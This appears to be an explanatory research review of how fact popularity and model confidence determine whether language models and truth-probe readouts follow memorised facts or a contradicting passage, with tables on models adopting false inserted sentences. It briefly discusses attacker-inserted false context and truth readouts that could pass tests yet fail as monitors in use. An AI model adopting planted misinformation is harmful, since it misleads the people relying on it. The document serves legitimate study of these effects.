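# How fact popularity and model confidence affect whether truth readouts follow memory or context

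## Memorised facts, contradicting passages and truth readouts

A large language model can draw an answer from its parameters, the numbers set during training, or from its prompt, the text it receives along with a question. The parameters hold many facts, but in a form that nobody can simply look up. Most of the time the two sources agree, or only one contains relevant information. When they contradict each other, the output usually follows one or the other, and many studies have examined which. Other studies have examined methods that try to read from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. The question of what these methods return when memory and prompt disagree falls between these two areas of research.

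For example, one prompt opens with "The capital of France is Rome" and then asks for the capital of France. Another opens with "The capital of Palau is Apia" and asks for the capital of Palau. Both opening sentences are false. The capital of France is Paris, and the capital of Palau, an island nation in the Pacific, is Ngerulmud. Apia is the capital of Samoa. The cases differ because Paris appears as the capital of France in an enormous number of documents, while Ngerulmud, a seat of government with no permanent population, appears in very few.

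Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built a dataset on this pattern by pairing each country with the capital of every other country (Poland with London, for example). They hypothesised that a model would be less likely to overwrite its own answer when the names were common in its training text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, use the same template on newer models.

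### Memory, context and conflict

Parametric memory is what a model learned in training and can state without a passage in the prompt. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes from text supplied when the model answers, and calls a contradiction between the two a "knowledge conflict". Its example changes one name in a passage about the First World War, so that the United States declares war on Taiwan instead of Germany. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) widens the term to include contradictions among passages in one prompt and contradictions within memory, which appear when a model answers the same question differently depending on its wording. The France and Palau examples are conflicts between context and memory. Consistency across wordings still matters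 to them, because it is one sign of a model's confidence in an answer. The other is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

To find out what a model has memorised, researchers ask the question with no passage at all. The reply is the closed-book answer. For France it will be Paris. A prompt that then asserts Rome is a contradicting passage, and it creates two rivals: Paris is the memory answer and Rome is the passage answer. Resistance means that the model keeps the memory answer although the passage contradicts it. Longpre and colleagues turn this into a number. If *p*ₒ is the share of prompts on which the model gives the original answer and *p*ₛ the share on which it gives the substitute, their memorisation ratio is

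*M* = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ).

Replies that match neither (Lyon, say) drop out of the ratio, so it covers only the contest between the two rivals.

A model may never have learned Palau's capital, in which case replying "Apia" shows only that it read the passage, not that the passage overrode its memory. Studies guard against this to different degrees. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) describes a procedure that collects a model's closed-book answers, then keeps only the questions where the answer conflicts with the passage. *Task Matters* (2025) is stricter. It counts a claim as part of a model's parametric belief only if the model gives the same answer under every variation of the prompt and rejects the alternatives, and it treats the resulting set as a lower bound on the model's beliefs. Both approaches have drawbacks, mainly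 for obscure facts. A loose filter may count ignorance as memory yielding to context, while a strict one will probably keep few facts like Ngerulmud, and those may not be typical. The Palau example assumes a model that answers "Ngerulmud" when nothing in the prompt interferes.

Popularity means how often a fact or its subject appears in text. Researchers can rarely count this directly, so they use stand-ins such as Wikipedia page views.

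### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens and outputs new lists. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations at that layer. The activations at the final token of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence, so many researchers use them to represent it.

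A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts some property of the text. Alain and Bengio set out the linear kind in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Their probes leave the model as it was and only measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at a given layer. For the property "true or false" a linear probe has the form

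*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and the constant, and uses the function σ to convert the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Geometrically, *w* defines a line through the space of activations, and a statement's score depends only on its position along that line. The line is called a truth direction if true statements gather towards one end and false ones towards the other.

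Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports a common argument for using such a simple classifier, which is that a linear probe picks up features the model itself uses, whereas a more complex probe may compute something the model never uses. This is an assumption, and even a linear probe shows only that information is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution about drawing conclusions from that. In the example, a probe might recover "Paris" from the activations of a model that answers "Rome", even if "Paris" had no part in producing the answer.

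An ordinary truth probe is trained on statements already labelled true or false. Label-free readouts usually rely instead on contrast pairs, which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced for this purpose in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A contrast pair is a question with two possible answers, written out once with each answer. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Are cats mammals?", followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in the other. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so a method can search for a direction that separates the texts in each pair without labels showing which one is true. Contrast-consistent search, the method of Burns and colleagues, does this by looking for scores that behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation.

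A "label-free" method fits a direction without labels, but may still use labels to decide which end of that direction means "true". Burns and colleagues sketch a way to decide without labels, but in their main tests they try both ends and report whichever gives the higher accuracy. This hardly matters for a question such as whether cats are mammals. It matters more when there are two rival notions of a right answer, because the choice of end may then favour one of them.

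The term "truth readout" covers scores computed from a model's output probabilities as well as those computed from its activations. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also compute a truth score from output probabilities, as the log-probability of a positive token such as "Yes" minus that of a negative token such as "No".

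Suppose a contrast pair follows a passage that contradicts the model's memory. Both texts begin with "The capital of Palau is Apia" and then ask whether Apia is the capital of Palau, but one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". Both contain the false sentence, so its presence does not distinguish them. Their endings differ in more than truth, because "Yes" agrees with the passage and contradicts memory, while "No" does the reverse. A direction that separates the two texts could be tracking agreement with the passage or agreement with memory.

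### Claims that people cannot check

Label-free readouts are appealing because the usual ways of training language models can teach them errors. A model trained to imitate human text may learn human errors, and one trained on human ratings may, as Burns and colleagues point out, produce errors that the raters fail to notice. Both problems should get worse as models take on work that few people can judge. Canavan and colleagues describe two responses. One is to train on easy tasks with known answers and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The other, which they call unsupervised elicitation, is to try, without external labels, to draw out what the model has already learned.

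Farquhar and colleagues add a subtler reason for avoiding labels. People have no ground truth for a model's knowledge, only their own view of the facts. A probe trained on human labels might therefore learn to predict what the labellers think, and repeat their mistakes even where the model's knowledge is correct.

Burns and colleagues also hoped that a good readout would stay accurate even when a misleading prompt made the model's output wrong. They reasoned that such a prompt should change the output but not the model's latent knowledge. In the France and Palau examples, the readout would then return Paris and Ngerulmud whatever the prompt contained.

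### The question about France and Palau

Take a single prompt with a contradicting passage in it. Let *m* be the memory answer and *c* the passage answer. The model's own reply will normally be one of them. The readout, for its part, gives a truth score *T* to the claim that *m* is the capital and another to the claim that *c* is. Write the difference as

*D* = *T*(*m*) − *T*(*c*).

When *D* is above zero the readout follows memory, and when it is below zero the readout follows the passage.

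Suppose a model still answers "Paris" for the capital of France after reading a false sentence, but switches from "Ngerulmud" to "Apia" for the capital of Palau. Under the hypothesis of a popularity split, *D* differs in the same way. It is positive for France and negative for Palau, so the same readout follows memory for a popular fact and the passage for an obscure one.

*D* need not differ in sign between France and Palau. It could be positive for both, and the readout would then recover Ngerulmud from a model that had just answered "Apia", which is what Burns and colleagues would want. It could be negative for both, and the readout would then favour Rome while the model answers "Paris". Or it could be smaller for Palau than for France without changing sign, in which case popularity would affect the size of *D* but not which answer the readout favours. No published experiment seems to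 have compared *D* for popular and obscure facts under contradicting passages, so the evidence has to come indirectly from work on conflicts between memory and context and work on truth readouts.

A split would make test results less reliable as a guide to how a readout behaves in use. People test a readout on questions whose answers they know, and many of those answers are common knowledge. But they want to use it on claims they cannot check, some of which are likely to be more like the Palau example. A readout could pass the tests by following memory and then, in use, repeat whatever the prompt contained.

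### Truth, memory and the passage

A truth score might reflect what is true, what the model memorised, or what the passage asserts. Calling a probe a "truth" probe does not establish which of these it measures, and it is not obvious which one a good readout should measure.

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that a degree of belief should respond to relevant information in the text. They distinguish two ways an earlier sentence could affect a score. The model might treat whatever the text asserts as correct, or it might disregard the assertion and rely on its own degree of belief in that sentence. "The capital of France is Rome" would count as new information in the first case and as a mistake in the second. Either could be sensible, depending on the purpose of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues mention a model that memorised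 Argentina as the world champions in men's football, which stopped being true when Spain won the 2026 final. A prompt that reports the final should override that memory, but a false sentence inserted by an attacker should not.

Researchers often find a "factuality" direction using standalone questions and may then read it in the middle of a long conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, warn that the direction may not represent the same thing there. For France and Palau, a direction that matched memory with an empty prompt might match the passage when the prompt includes one.

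There are other candidates besides these three. Farquhar and colleagues consider readouts that pick up the opinion of a character in the prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separates the claims of a role that a model is playing, such as a flat-earther, from the model's "default belief", the position that the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. This is close to a steady closed-book answer. The paper also excludes every question on which the default belief is false, which is reasonable for its purpose but makes truth and memory coincide throughout its data.

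For both Paris and Ngerulmud, the true answer is also the memory answer, and the passage is false. If a readout favours Ngerulmud over Apia, we can't tell from this case alone whether it tracks the truth or only the model's memory. Xu and colleagues name two main causes of conflict, misinformation in the text and outdated memory, and these examples involve only misinformation. Palau can also illustrate outdated memory. Its capital was Koror until October 2006, so a model trained on a lot of older text might well have memorised Koror.

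| Case | True answer | Memory answer | Passage answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, false passage | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| Palau, false passage | Ngerulmud | Ngerulmud | Apia |
| Palau, outdated memory, correct passage | Ngerulmud | Koror | Ngerulmud |
| Palau, outdated memory, false passage | Ngerulmud | Koror | Apia |

When the model's memory is outdated and the passage is correct, a readout that only repeats the prompt would look truthful, and one that follows memory would look broken. The remembered answer, the passage's answer and the true answer all differ only when memory is outdated and the passage is also false. In that case, the readout's preference shows which answer it follows.

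## Measuring how popular a fact is and how confident a model is in it

Many studies of obscure facts use PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) published with *When Not to Trust Language Models*. Each question comes from a fact in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts in three parts: a subject (Palau), a relation (capital) and an answer (Ngerulmud). Mallen and colleagues measured popularity by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. They used page views as a proxy for how often people discuss the subject on the web, since frequent discussion should make a fact easier for a model to memorise. They didn't measure this directly because counting entities in billions of words takes a lot of computation or gives noisy results, and the developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training text.

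### Page views, language editions and counts

Page views measure how often people read about something, which may differ from how often it appears in a model's training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared the two for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. It counted their mentions in 7.4 trillion tokens of training text for the OLMo models, which was possible because the developers publish all of that text. The rank correlation between mentions and page views, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.755. It was only 0.10 among the least-mentioned entities and 0.41 among the most-mentioned.

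The sampling explains part of this. Out of 5,000 entities of each type, the sample includes only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, while the narrow range within each group lowers the correlation within that group. Page views are probably accurate enough to separate France from Palau but too rough to rank two obscure villages.

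Other comparisons give quite different figures. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.814 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their counts in The Pile, an open collection of training text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports 0.351 between page views and counts in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Matching names is hard, which may account for some of the difference. One of the least popular concepts in the first study is the well-known video game Dark Souls, with 49 mentions. The count probably covers only the exact page title, "Dark Souls (video game)", which few people would write in a sentence.

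Another measure is the number of Wikipedia language editions that have a page on the entity. It is steadier than page views, since a week of news coverage hardly changes it. But nearly every country has a page in well over a hundred languages, so Palau scores much closer to France on this measure than on page views.

Word-frequency scores are even easier to compute. A common one is the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words, so a word that appears once in a million words scores 3. But the score is for a string of letters, so "Georgia" gets a single score that combines the country and the American state. When one entity has several names, the score for each name understates how often the entity is mentioned. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts mentions of an entity separately from uses of a particular name for it, which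 would matter for a question about "Burma" rather than "Myanmar".

The closest available measure of an entity's popularity is how often it is mentioned in the model's own training text. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 211.5 million mentions of France and 6.8 million of Luxembourg in the text used for OLMo 2, adding up the different names of each country. Such counts are possible only for models with open training data, and searching for a name can also find passages about something else. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained a collection of small models on Wikipedia with every mention linked to an entity, and compared these links with ordinary string searches. The share of retrieved passages that really mentioned the entity fell as low as 27% for string searches and stayed above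 97% for links.

### Subject, answer and pair

Even a perfect count of mentions of "France" would include text about wine, football and elections that is unrelated to the fact being measured. A fact joins a subject to an answer, and each has its own popularity. PopQA lists page views for both, and *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) averages them into one score, so a famous subject with an obscure answer can score the same as an obscure subject with a famous answer.

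In *How Knowledge Popularity Influences and Enhances LLM Knowledge Boundary Perception*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measure the popularity of the subject and the answer separately, using language editions for each. They also count the Wikipedia articles that mention both. For France and Paris, all three measures are high. Palau is a moderately popular subject, but its capital, Ngerulmud, is a very obscure answer, so few articles mention both, although almost every article that mentions Ngerulmud also mentions Palau.

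Of the three measures, the pair count comes closest to the popularity of a fact, but it leaves out the relation. For example, many articles mention Barack Obama and Chicago together, even though he was born in Honolulu.

### Probability, entropy and agreement

Confidence depends on the model as well as the fact. With no passage in the prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and most measures of confidence describe some feature of that distribution. The simplest is the probability of the reply itself. For a question *q* and a reply *a* made of tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₜ, it is the product

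*P*(*a* | *q*) = *P*(*a*₁ | *q*) × *P*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) × … × *P*(*a*ₜ | *q*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁).

The product of the token probabilities tends to be low for long replies, so Ni and colleagues average the probabilities instead. But the average can overstate a model's confidence in a name, because the later tokens are easy to predict once the name has begun. If a model splits "Ngerulmud" into four tokens, gives the first a probability of 0.5, and is certain of the other three, the product is 0.5 but the average is 0.875.

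Entropy takes in the alternatives too. Over the possible replies it is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*),

which is zero when one reply has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Plain entropy treats "Paris" and "The city of Paris" as rivals. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, first puts replies with the same meaning into a group *g*, adds up their probabilities, and then applies the same formula to the groups:

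*SE* = −Σ *p*(*g*) log₂ *p*(*g*).

The table applies these measures to two invented distributions.

| | France | Palau |
|---|---|---|
| Replies and probabilities | "Paris" 0.60, "The city of Paris" 0.38, "Lyon" 0.02 | "Ngerulmud" 0.50, "Koror" 0.30, "Koror City" 0.10, "Melekeok" 0.10 |
| Probability of the top reply | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the top group | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | 1.09 bits | 1.69 bits |
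| Semantic entropy | 0.14 bits | 1.36 bits |

Before grouping, the model looks only slightly more confident about France than about Palau. Nearly all of its apparent uncertainty about France is over wording, so grouping removes it. Most of its uncertainty about Palau remains, because Ngerulmud and Koror are different places.

Researchers can't list every possible reply, so they estimate semantic entropy from a sample, and the result depends on how they do it. In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) average −log *p*(*g*) over the groups that appear in the sample, weighting each group equally. For the France distribution, this gives 0.03 bits if every sampled reply means Paris. A single "Lyon" raises it to 2.84 bits, above the 1.88 bits for Palau when all three of its groups appear. With ten samples, "Lyon" will appear at least once about 18% of the time. A score for one question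 can therefore be quite unstable, even if averages over many questions are useful.

Agreement avoids probabilities altogether. The researcher asks the question *N* times and takes the share of the most common answer:

*A* = max *n*(*g*) / *N*,

where *n*(*g*) is the number of replies in group *g*. For the distributions in the table, *A* would come out near 0.98 for France and 0.50 for Palau. A stricter version also changes the wording between attempts, which catches answers that depend on one phrasing.

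A researcher can also ask the model to state its confidence or to judge whether its own answer is right, even when the developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. But the model generates this reply as a separate output, so it may not match the probability distribution behind the original answer.

None of these formulas contains the true answer. An older model that puts 0.95 on Koror is confident by all of them.

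### Popularity against accuracy and confidence

In 2022, Mallen and colleagues tested ten models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3, and found that accuracy without a passage rose with the popularity of the subject for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model. On the 4,000 least popular questions, that GPT-3 model answered 19% correctly, against 15% for a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the gains from larger models are mostly on popular facts. The exception was questions about which country something belongs to, where accuracy was high regardless of popularity, probably because models can guess the country from the name.

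Researchers using open training data have since replaced page views with counts of how often facts appear in that data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it, from early in training onwards. The largest model Gottesman and colleagues trained, with 1 billion parameters, answered 7.4% of PopQA questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together.

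Ni and colleagues measured the accuracy and confidence of two open models and ChatGPT on questions about film directors, the singers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. Both were generally higher for more popular facts, and the pair count usually had the strongest correlation with each. For Llama 3 on the song questions, the pair count had a correlation of 0.52 with accuracy and 0.50 with confidence, compared with 0.28 and 0.37 for the popularity of the song alone.

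In seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the subject's popularity tracked confidence more closely than accuracy. A familiar name in the question seems to raise confidence whether or not the model can answer correctly. The models were also overconfident, especially on obscure facts. Qwen2 named the right birthplace for 10% of the basketball players, but its average confidence was 75%. Averaging token probabilities may account for some of that gap.

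In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured several kinds of confidence. They picked entities that appear often in OLMo 2's training text and others that appear exactly once, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them on which guessing would score 25%.

| | Frequent, 7B model | Seen once, 7B model | Frequent, 32B model | Seen once, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 53.6% | 92.2% | 68.2% |
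| Agreement across samples | 92.7% | 74.0% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Answer probability, adjusted for length | 72.8% | 42.1% | 60.2% | 48.1% |
| Correct judgements of its own answers | 25.4% | 43.2% | 92.3% | 67.0% |

The values in the first three rows all fall as entities become rarer. For frequent entities, the larger model has a lower answer probability than the smaller one but is right more often, so a given probability doesn't mean the same thing in two models.

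The last row shows how unreliable self-assessment can be in a small model. Ye and colleagues describe the 7-billion-parameter model as overconfident, but the figures look more like underconfidence, since a model that rejected all its own answers would score 13.5% on frequent entities and 46.4% on rare ones. Multiple choice probably also makes the rare facts look better known than they are, because a model can often eliminate wrong options without having memorised the right one.

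### Popular but uncertain, obscure but firm

These are correlations, and many facts don't fit them. France is a very popular subject, but few documents mention who its finance minister was in 1887. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 and sorted them into three levels by the subject's page views. The model answered only 52% of the questions at the highest level correctly.

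They then divided the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If the block changed the output distribution more than it did, on average, for correct answers, they attributed the error to something the model had learned about the subject. Their example is the answer that Obama was born in Chicago. These errors made up 14% of all answers at the highest level of popularity and 1% at the lowest.

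Existing methods that detect false answers from internal states or output probabilities did little better than chance on these errors, although they caught most of the others. This suggests that the model produces these errors about as confidently as facts. It should be similarly confident in a misconception that many documents repeat, and a pair count would score that misconception as a popular fact.

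A model can also be confident about a rare fact. The larger model in Ye and colleagues chose the same option in more than 80% of samples for entities it had seen once. One reason is that a rare fact may have no conflicting version. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) separates how often a model saw a fact from whether the fact has one version or several, as does *DYNAMICQA*. Older text gives Koror, not Ngerulmud, as Palau's capital. A model might be more confident about the capital of an equally obscure region that never moved its government.

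### Weak memory and absent memory

A flat distribution can mean that the model has stored an answer weakly or that it has stored none. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, among them GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. To test storage, they show the model the original text up to the point where the answer would appear, and either let it continue or ask for the answer directly. Each question gets a grade

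*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*),

where *c* is the number of correct replies and *i* the number of incorrect ones out of eight. A model has stored the fact if either version scores above 0.5. It can recall the fact if four ordinary questions, two in each direction (the capital of Palau, and the country whose capital is Ngerulmud), all score above 0.5.

Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It could recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. The test may overstate how much the model had stored, since a paragraph of context can help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues picked answers that are hard to guess from the text. The least-viewed fifth of their pages also may not be as obscure as the least popular facts in PopQA. Even so, poor recall of rare facts no longer looks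 like good evidence that the strongest recent models haven't stored them, though it might have in 2022.

Letting Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering raised its recall of rare facts by about 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for popular ones. So whether a model appears to have an answer about Palau in memory may depend on whether the experimenter lets it reason first.

If a model has stored nothing about the capital of Palau, it has no memory that could conflict with a passage. Asked without a passage, it will probably still name a town, and may well name a popular one, since Ni and colleagues found that models' wrong answers tended to be better-known entities than the true answers. That name would only be a guess, not a memory, so there is no *m* in the difference *D* = *T*(*m*) − *T*(*c*). A researcher could still compute a truth score for "Ngerulmud", but the model does not connect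 that name with the question.

By contrast, a model with the Palau distribution in the table puts half its probability on Ngerulmud, so the passage has to shift probability away from that answer, even if it does so easily.

Models should lack a stored answer more often for obscure facts, though the figures for Gemini 3 Pro suggest that such gaps may now be rare in the strongest models. If researchers count guesses as memories, part of the difference they find between popular and obscure facts will come from questions where the model had no memory to conflict with the context. Filtering by closed-book answers removes most of these questions, but it also removes some facts that the model has stored but cannot recall.

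## Do models keep popular facts when a passage contradicts them?

### The first experiments

In 2021 Longpre and colleagues ran an early test of resistance without collecting closed-book answers. They fine-tuned T5, a language model, to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and kept the questions it answered correctly with the original passage. They then replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same kind and asked again. A correct first answer could come from memory or from reading, so it is weak evidence that the model had memorised the fact. The evidence is stronger for questions that T5 had seen during fine-tuning.

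On those questions the memorisation ratio was 29.5%. It was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had come up in fine-tuning, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. In the first two groups it rose from under 15% in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% in the largest (11 billion). Models fine-tuned with less relevant passages kept the original answer more often, presumably because reading the passages had helped them less. When Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted names to the fine-tuning data, which rewarded models for using the passage, the ratio on familiar questions fell to 2.6%.

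These comparisons are between answers that did and did not appear in fine-tuning. In 2023, Yu and colleagues studied how common the subject was in pretraining by counting the documents that mention each country in The Pile, the training text of the Pythia models. They sorted 248 countries into ten groups and gave the models prompts containing one false sentence followed by the question. In both the Pythia and GPT-2 families, answers from memory became more common as the country appeared more often, and also as more documents mentioned the country together with its capital. Larger models answered from memory more often overall, but this increase appeared first for frequent countries and reached rarer ones only at larger sizes.

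Yu and colleagues did not remove countries whose capitals the model had never learned, so some of this gradient could reflect missing knowledge. In the 2026 replication by Fouilhé and colleagues, the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters gave the memory answer on 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries, 15% for the third tenth, 37% for the fifth and 67% for the most frequent. With no false sentence in the prompt, models of that size and above named the right capital at least 85% of the time. Even if every unknown capital belonged to a rare country, they would account for only the rarest tenth and half of the next. The rise from 15% to 67% starts at the third tenth, so it probably reflects a real difference in how often the model keeps a known answer when the prompt contradicts it.

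### Famous and obscure substitutes

The two early studies seem to disagree about how the popularity of a substituted answer affects whether models adopt it. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 was more likely to adopt a substituted person when that person was popular. Yu and colleagues found the reverse for cities, with models adopting Beijing less often than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia.

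Both papers report these results, but they measure different things. Longpre and colleagues plot answers against the difference in page views between the original person and the substitute. This difference can favor the substitute because the substitute is famous or because the original is obscure. In the second case, the model may follow the passage because it barely memorized the original answer, so part of the trend may be the usual effect of the original's popularity. The trend was clear only for questions close to the fine-tuning data. With unpopular substitutes, T5 gave more answers that matched neither name, which suggests that it sometimes had trouble reproducing an unfamiliar name.

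The cities in the other study were all real capitals. Many documents say that Beijing is the capital of China, so "The capital of Poland is Beijing" contradicts well-known facts about both Poland and Beijing. "The capital of Poland is Palikir" also contradicts a fact about the substituted city, but one the model may have learned only weakly. In one of Longpre and colleagues' examples, a film star inserted at random into a passage about the gates of heaven has no such connection to the question. This difference could explain why fame helped the substitute in one experiment and hurt it in the other. Testing this explanation would require cities that are not capitals, including both famous ones, such as Sydney, and obscure ones, which neither study used.

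The disagreement matters for any measurement of the gradient. If the substitute's fame varies with the subject's, a researcher could mistake one effect for the other. Yu and colleagues avoid this by pairing every country with every other country's capital.

### Persuasion and susceptibility

A count of answers misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the reply. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, instead measure how far a context moves the whole distribution of answers. For a question *q* about some entity and a context *c*, the persuasion score is

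ψ(*c*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) log [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)],

where the sum runs over possible answers *a*. It is zero if the context changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The susceptibility of the question is the average persuasion score over contexts:

χ(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) ψ(*c*, *q*).

A high χ means that text in the prompt easily changes what the model would say about that entity.

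Neither score shows which answer the model gives. Suppose two models both assign 0.9 to Apia and 0.1 to Ngerulmud after reading "The capital of Palau is Apia". Before reading it, the first assigned 0.02 to Apia and 0.98 to Ngerulmud, while the second assigned 0.4 and 0.6. The persuasion score is 3.2 nats for the first model and only 0.55 for the second. Both now give the passage's answer, but the model with the firmer memory gets the higher score because its probabilities changed more.

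Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as official language, from the YAGO fact database. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more. They expected the model to be more susceptible to context about the invented entities, since it could have learned nothing about them. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a statistically significant difference in this direction for 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and 61 with yes-no questions. The smallest Pythia model showed no clear difference. Du and colleagues suggest that where the difference is missing, the model may have learned little about the real entities either.

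This comparison is between entities the model has some memory of and entities it has none of, so it doesn't measure the effect of popularity. The measure of popularity was how often each real entity appears within 50 words of its answer in The Pile. Its rank correlation with susceptibility was weak, at −0.23. Frequent pairs nearly always had low susceptibility, while the susceptibility of rare pairs could be high or low.

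Du and colleagues wrote 600 context sentences for each relation, but each entity appears in only six of them. If the average runs over all 600, as their description implies, it mostly reflects how the model reacts to sentences about other entities. They also approximate the distribution of answers using only next-token probabilities. Their result supports the idea that a model's answers about familiar entities are harder to influence, but it is weaker evidence about direct contradiction than it seems.

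### Five recent models

The Pythia and GPT-2 models are small and were not trained to act as assistants. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a preprint from May 2026, tests for the gradient in five much more capable models. It uses 450 PopQA questions, split into three groups of 150 by the subject's monthly page views. The low group ranges from 27 to 373 views, the middle group from 379 to 2,864 and the high group from 2,893 to 492,490. Each contradicting passage is a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter", when the director of that obscure film was Gus Trikonis.

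According to the preprint, earlier studies disagreed because they mixed three situations, or regimes. In the first, the model sees only the passage and the question. In the second, the model also has its own earlier answer to consider. The experiment sets this up by asking the question first, leaving the model's reply in the conversation, and then telling the model that a new source disagrees. In the third, the prompt specifies which source to use. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the passage's answer.

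| Model | Passage alone: low, high popularity | After committing to an answer: low, high | Told to use its own knowledge: low, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100%, 98.7% | 95.3%, 71.7% | 11.8%, 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3%, 98.7% | 94.6%, 71.0% | 11.8%, 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7%, 97.3% | 96.0%, 94.5% | 11.8%, 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3%, 94.0% | 64.4%, 43.4% | 76.5%, 39.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7%, 72.0% | 84.6%, 53.8% | 55.9%, 27.3% |

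With the passage alone, the four models other than Llama nearly always adopt its answer, even for popular facts. Once they have committed to an answer, all the models except Gemini follow the passage less often, and the drop is largest for popular facts. DeepSeek doesn't always keep its own answer when it doesn't follow the passage. About a quarter of its replies in this condition matched neither answer, although these were spread evenly over the three groups.

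The commitment has to be part of the conversation. When the same information came in a single message ("You said …", followed by the contradicting sentence), GPT-5.5 still followed the passage 98.2% of the time and showed no gradient, although Llama did.

The first reply may not work by strengthening memory. It also puts the memory answer into the prompt as text, so the model is choosing between two answers it can read. If that were the only effect, popularity should make no difference. But the reply may also signal confidence. If the model wrote "I'm not certain, but it may be …" about an obscure film, that hedge is a reason to switch. Models keep well-known answers more often when challenged, but this could be because they draw on memory again or because they respond to the tone of their earlier reply.

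### The coefficients as odds

The preprint also fits a regression to the answers that each model gave after committing itself. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a model that follows the passage 95% of the time has odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The regression has the form

log(odds of following) = α + β log(page views + 1).

Each additional unit of log page views multiplies the odds by *e*^β. The five values of β range from −0.376 for GPT-5.5 to −0.503 for Gemini, so each unit cuts the odds by 31% to 40%.

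These percentages are cuts in the odds, so the change in the share of answers depends on the starting point. If the logarithms are natural, as the percentages suggest, one unit is a 2.7-fold increase in page views, and a hundredfold increase is 4.6 units. With Claude's β of −0.391, a hundredfold increase multiplies the odds of following the passage by about 0.165. Odds of 19 to 1 would fall to 3.1 to 1, and the share of questions on which Claude follows the passage would drop from 95% to 76%.

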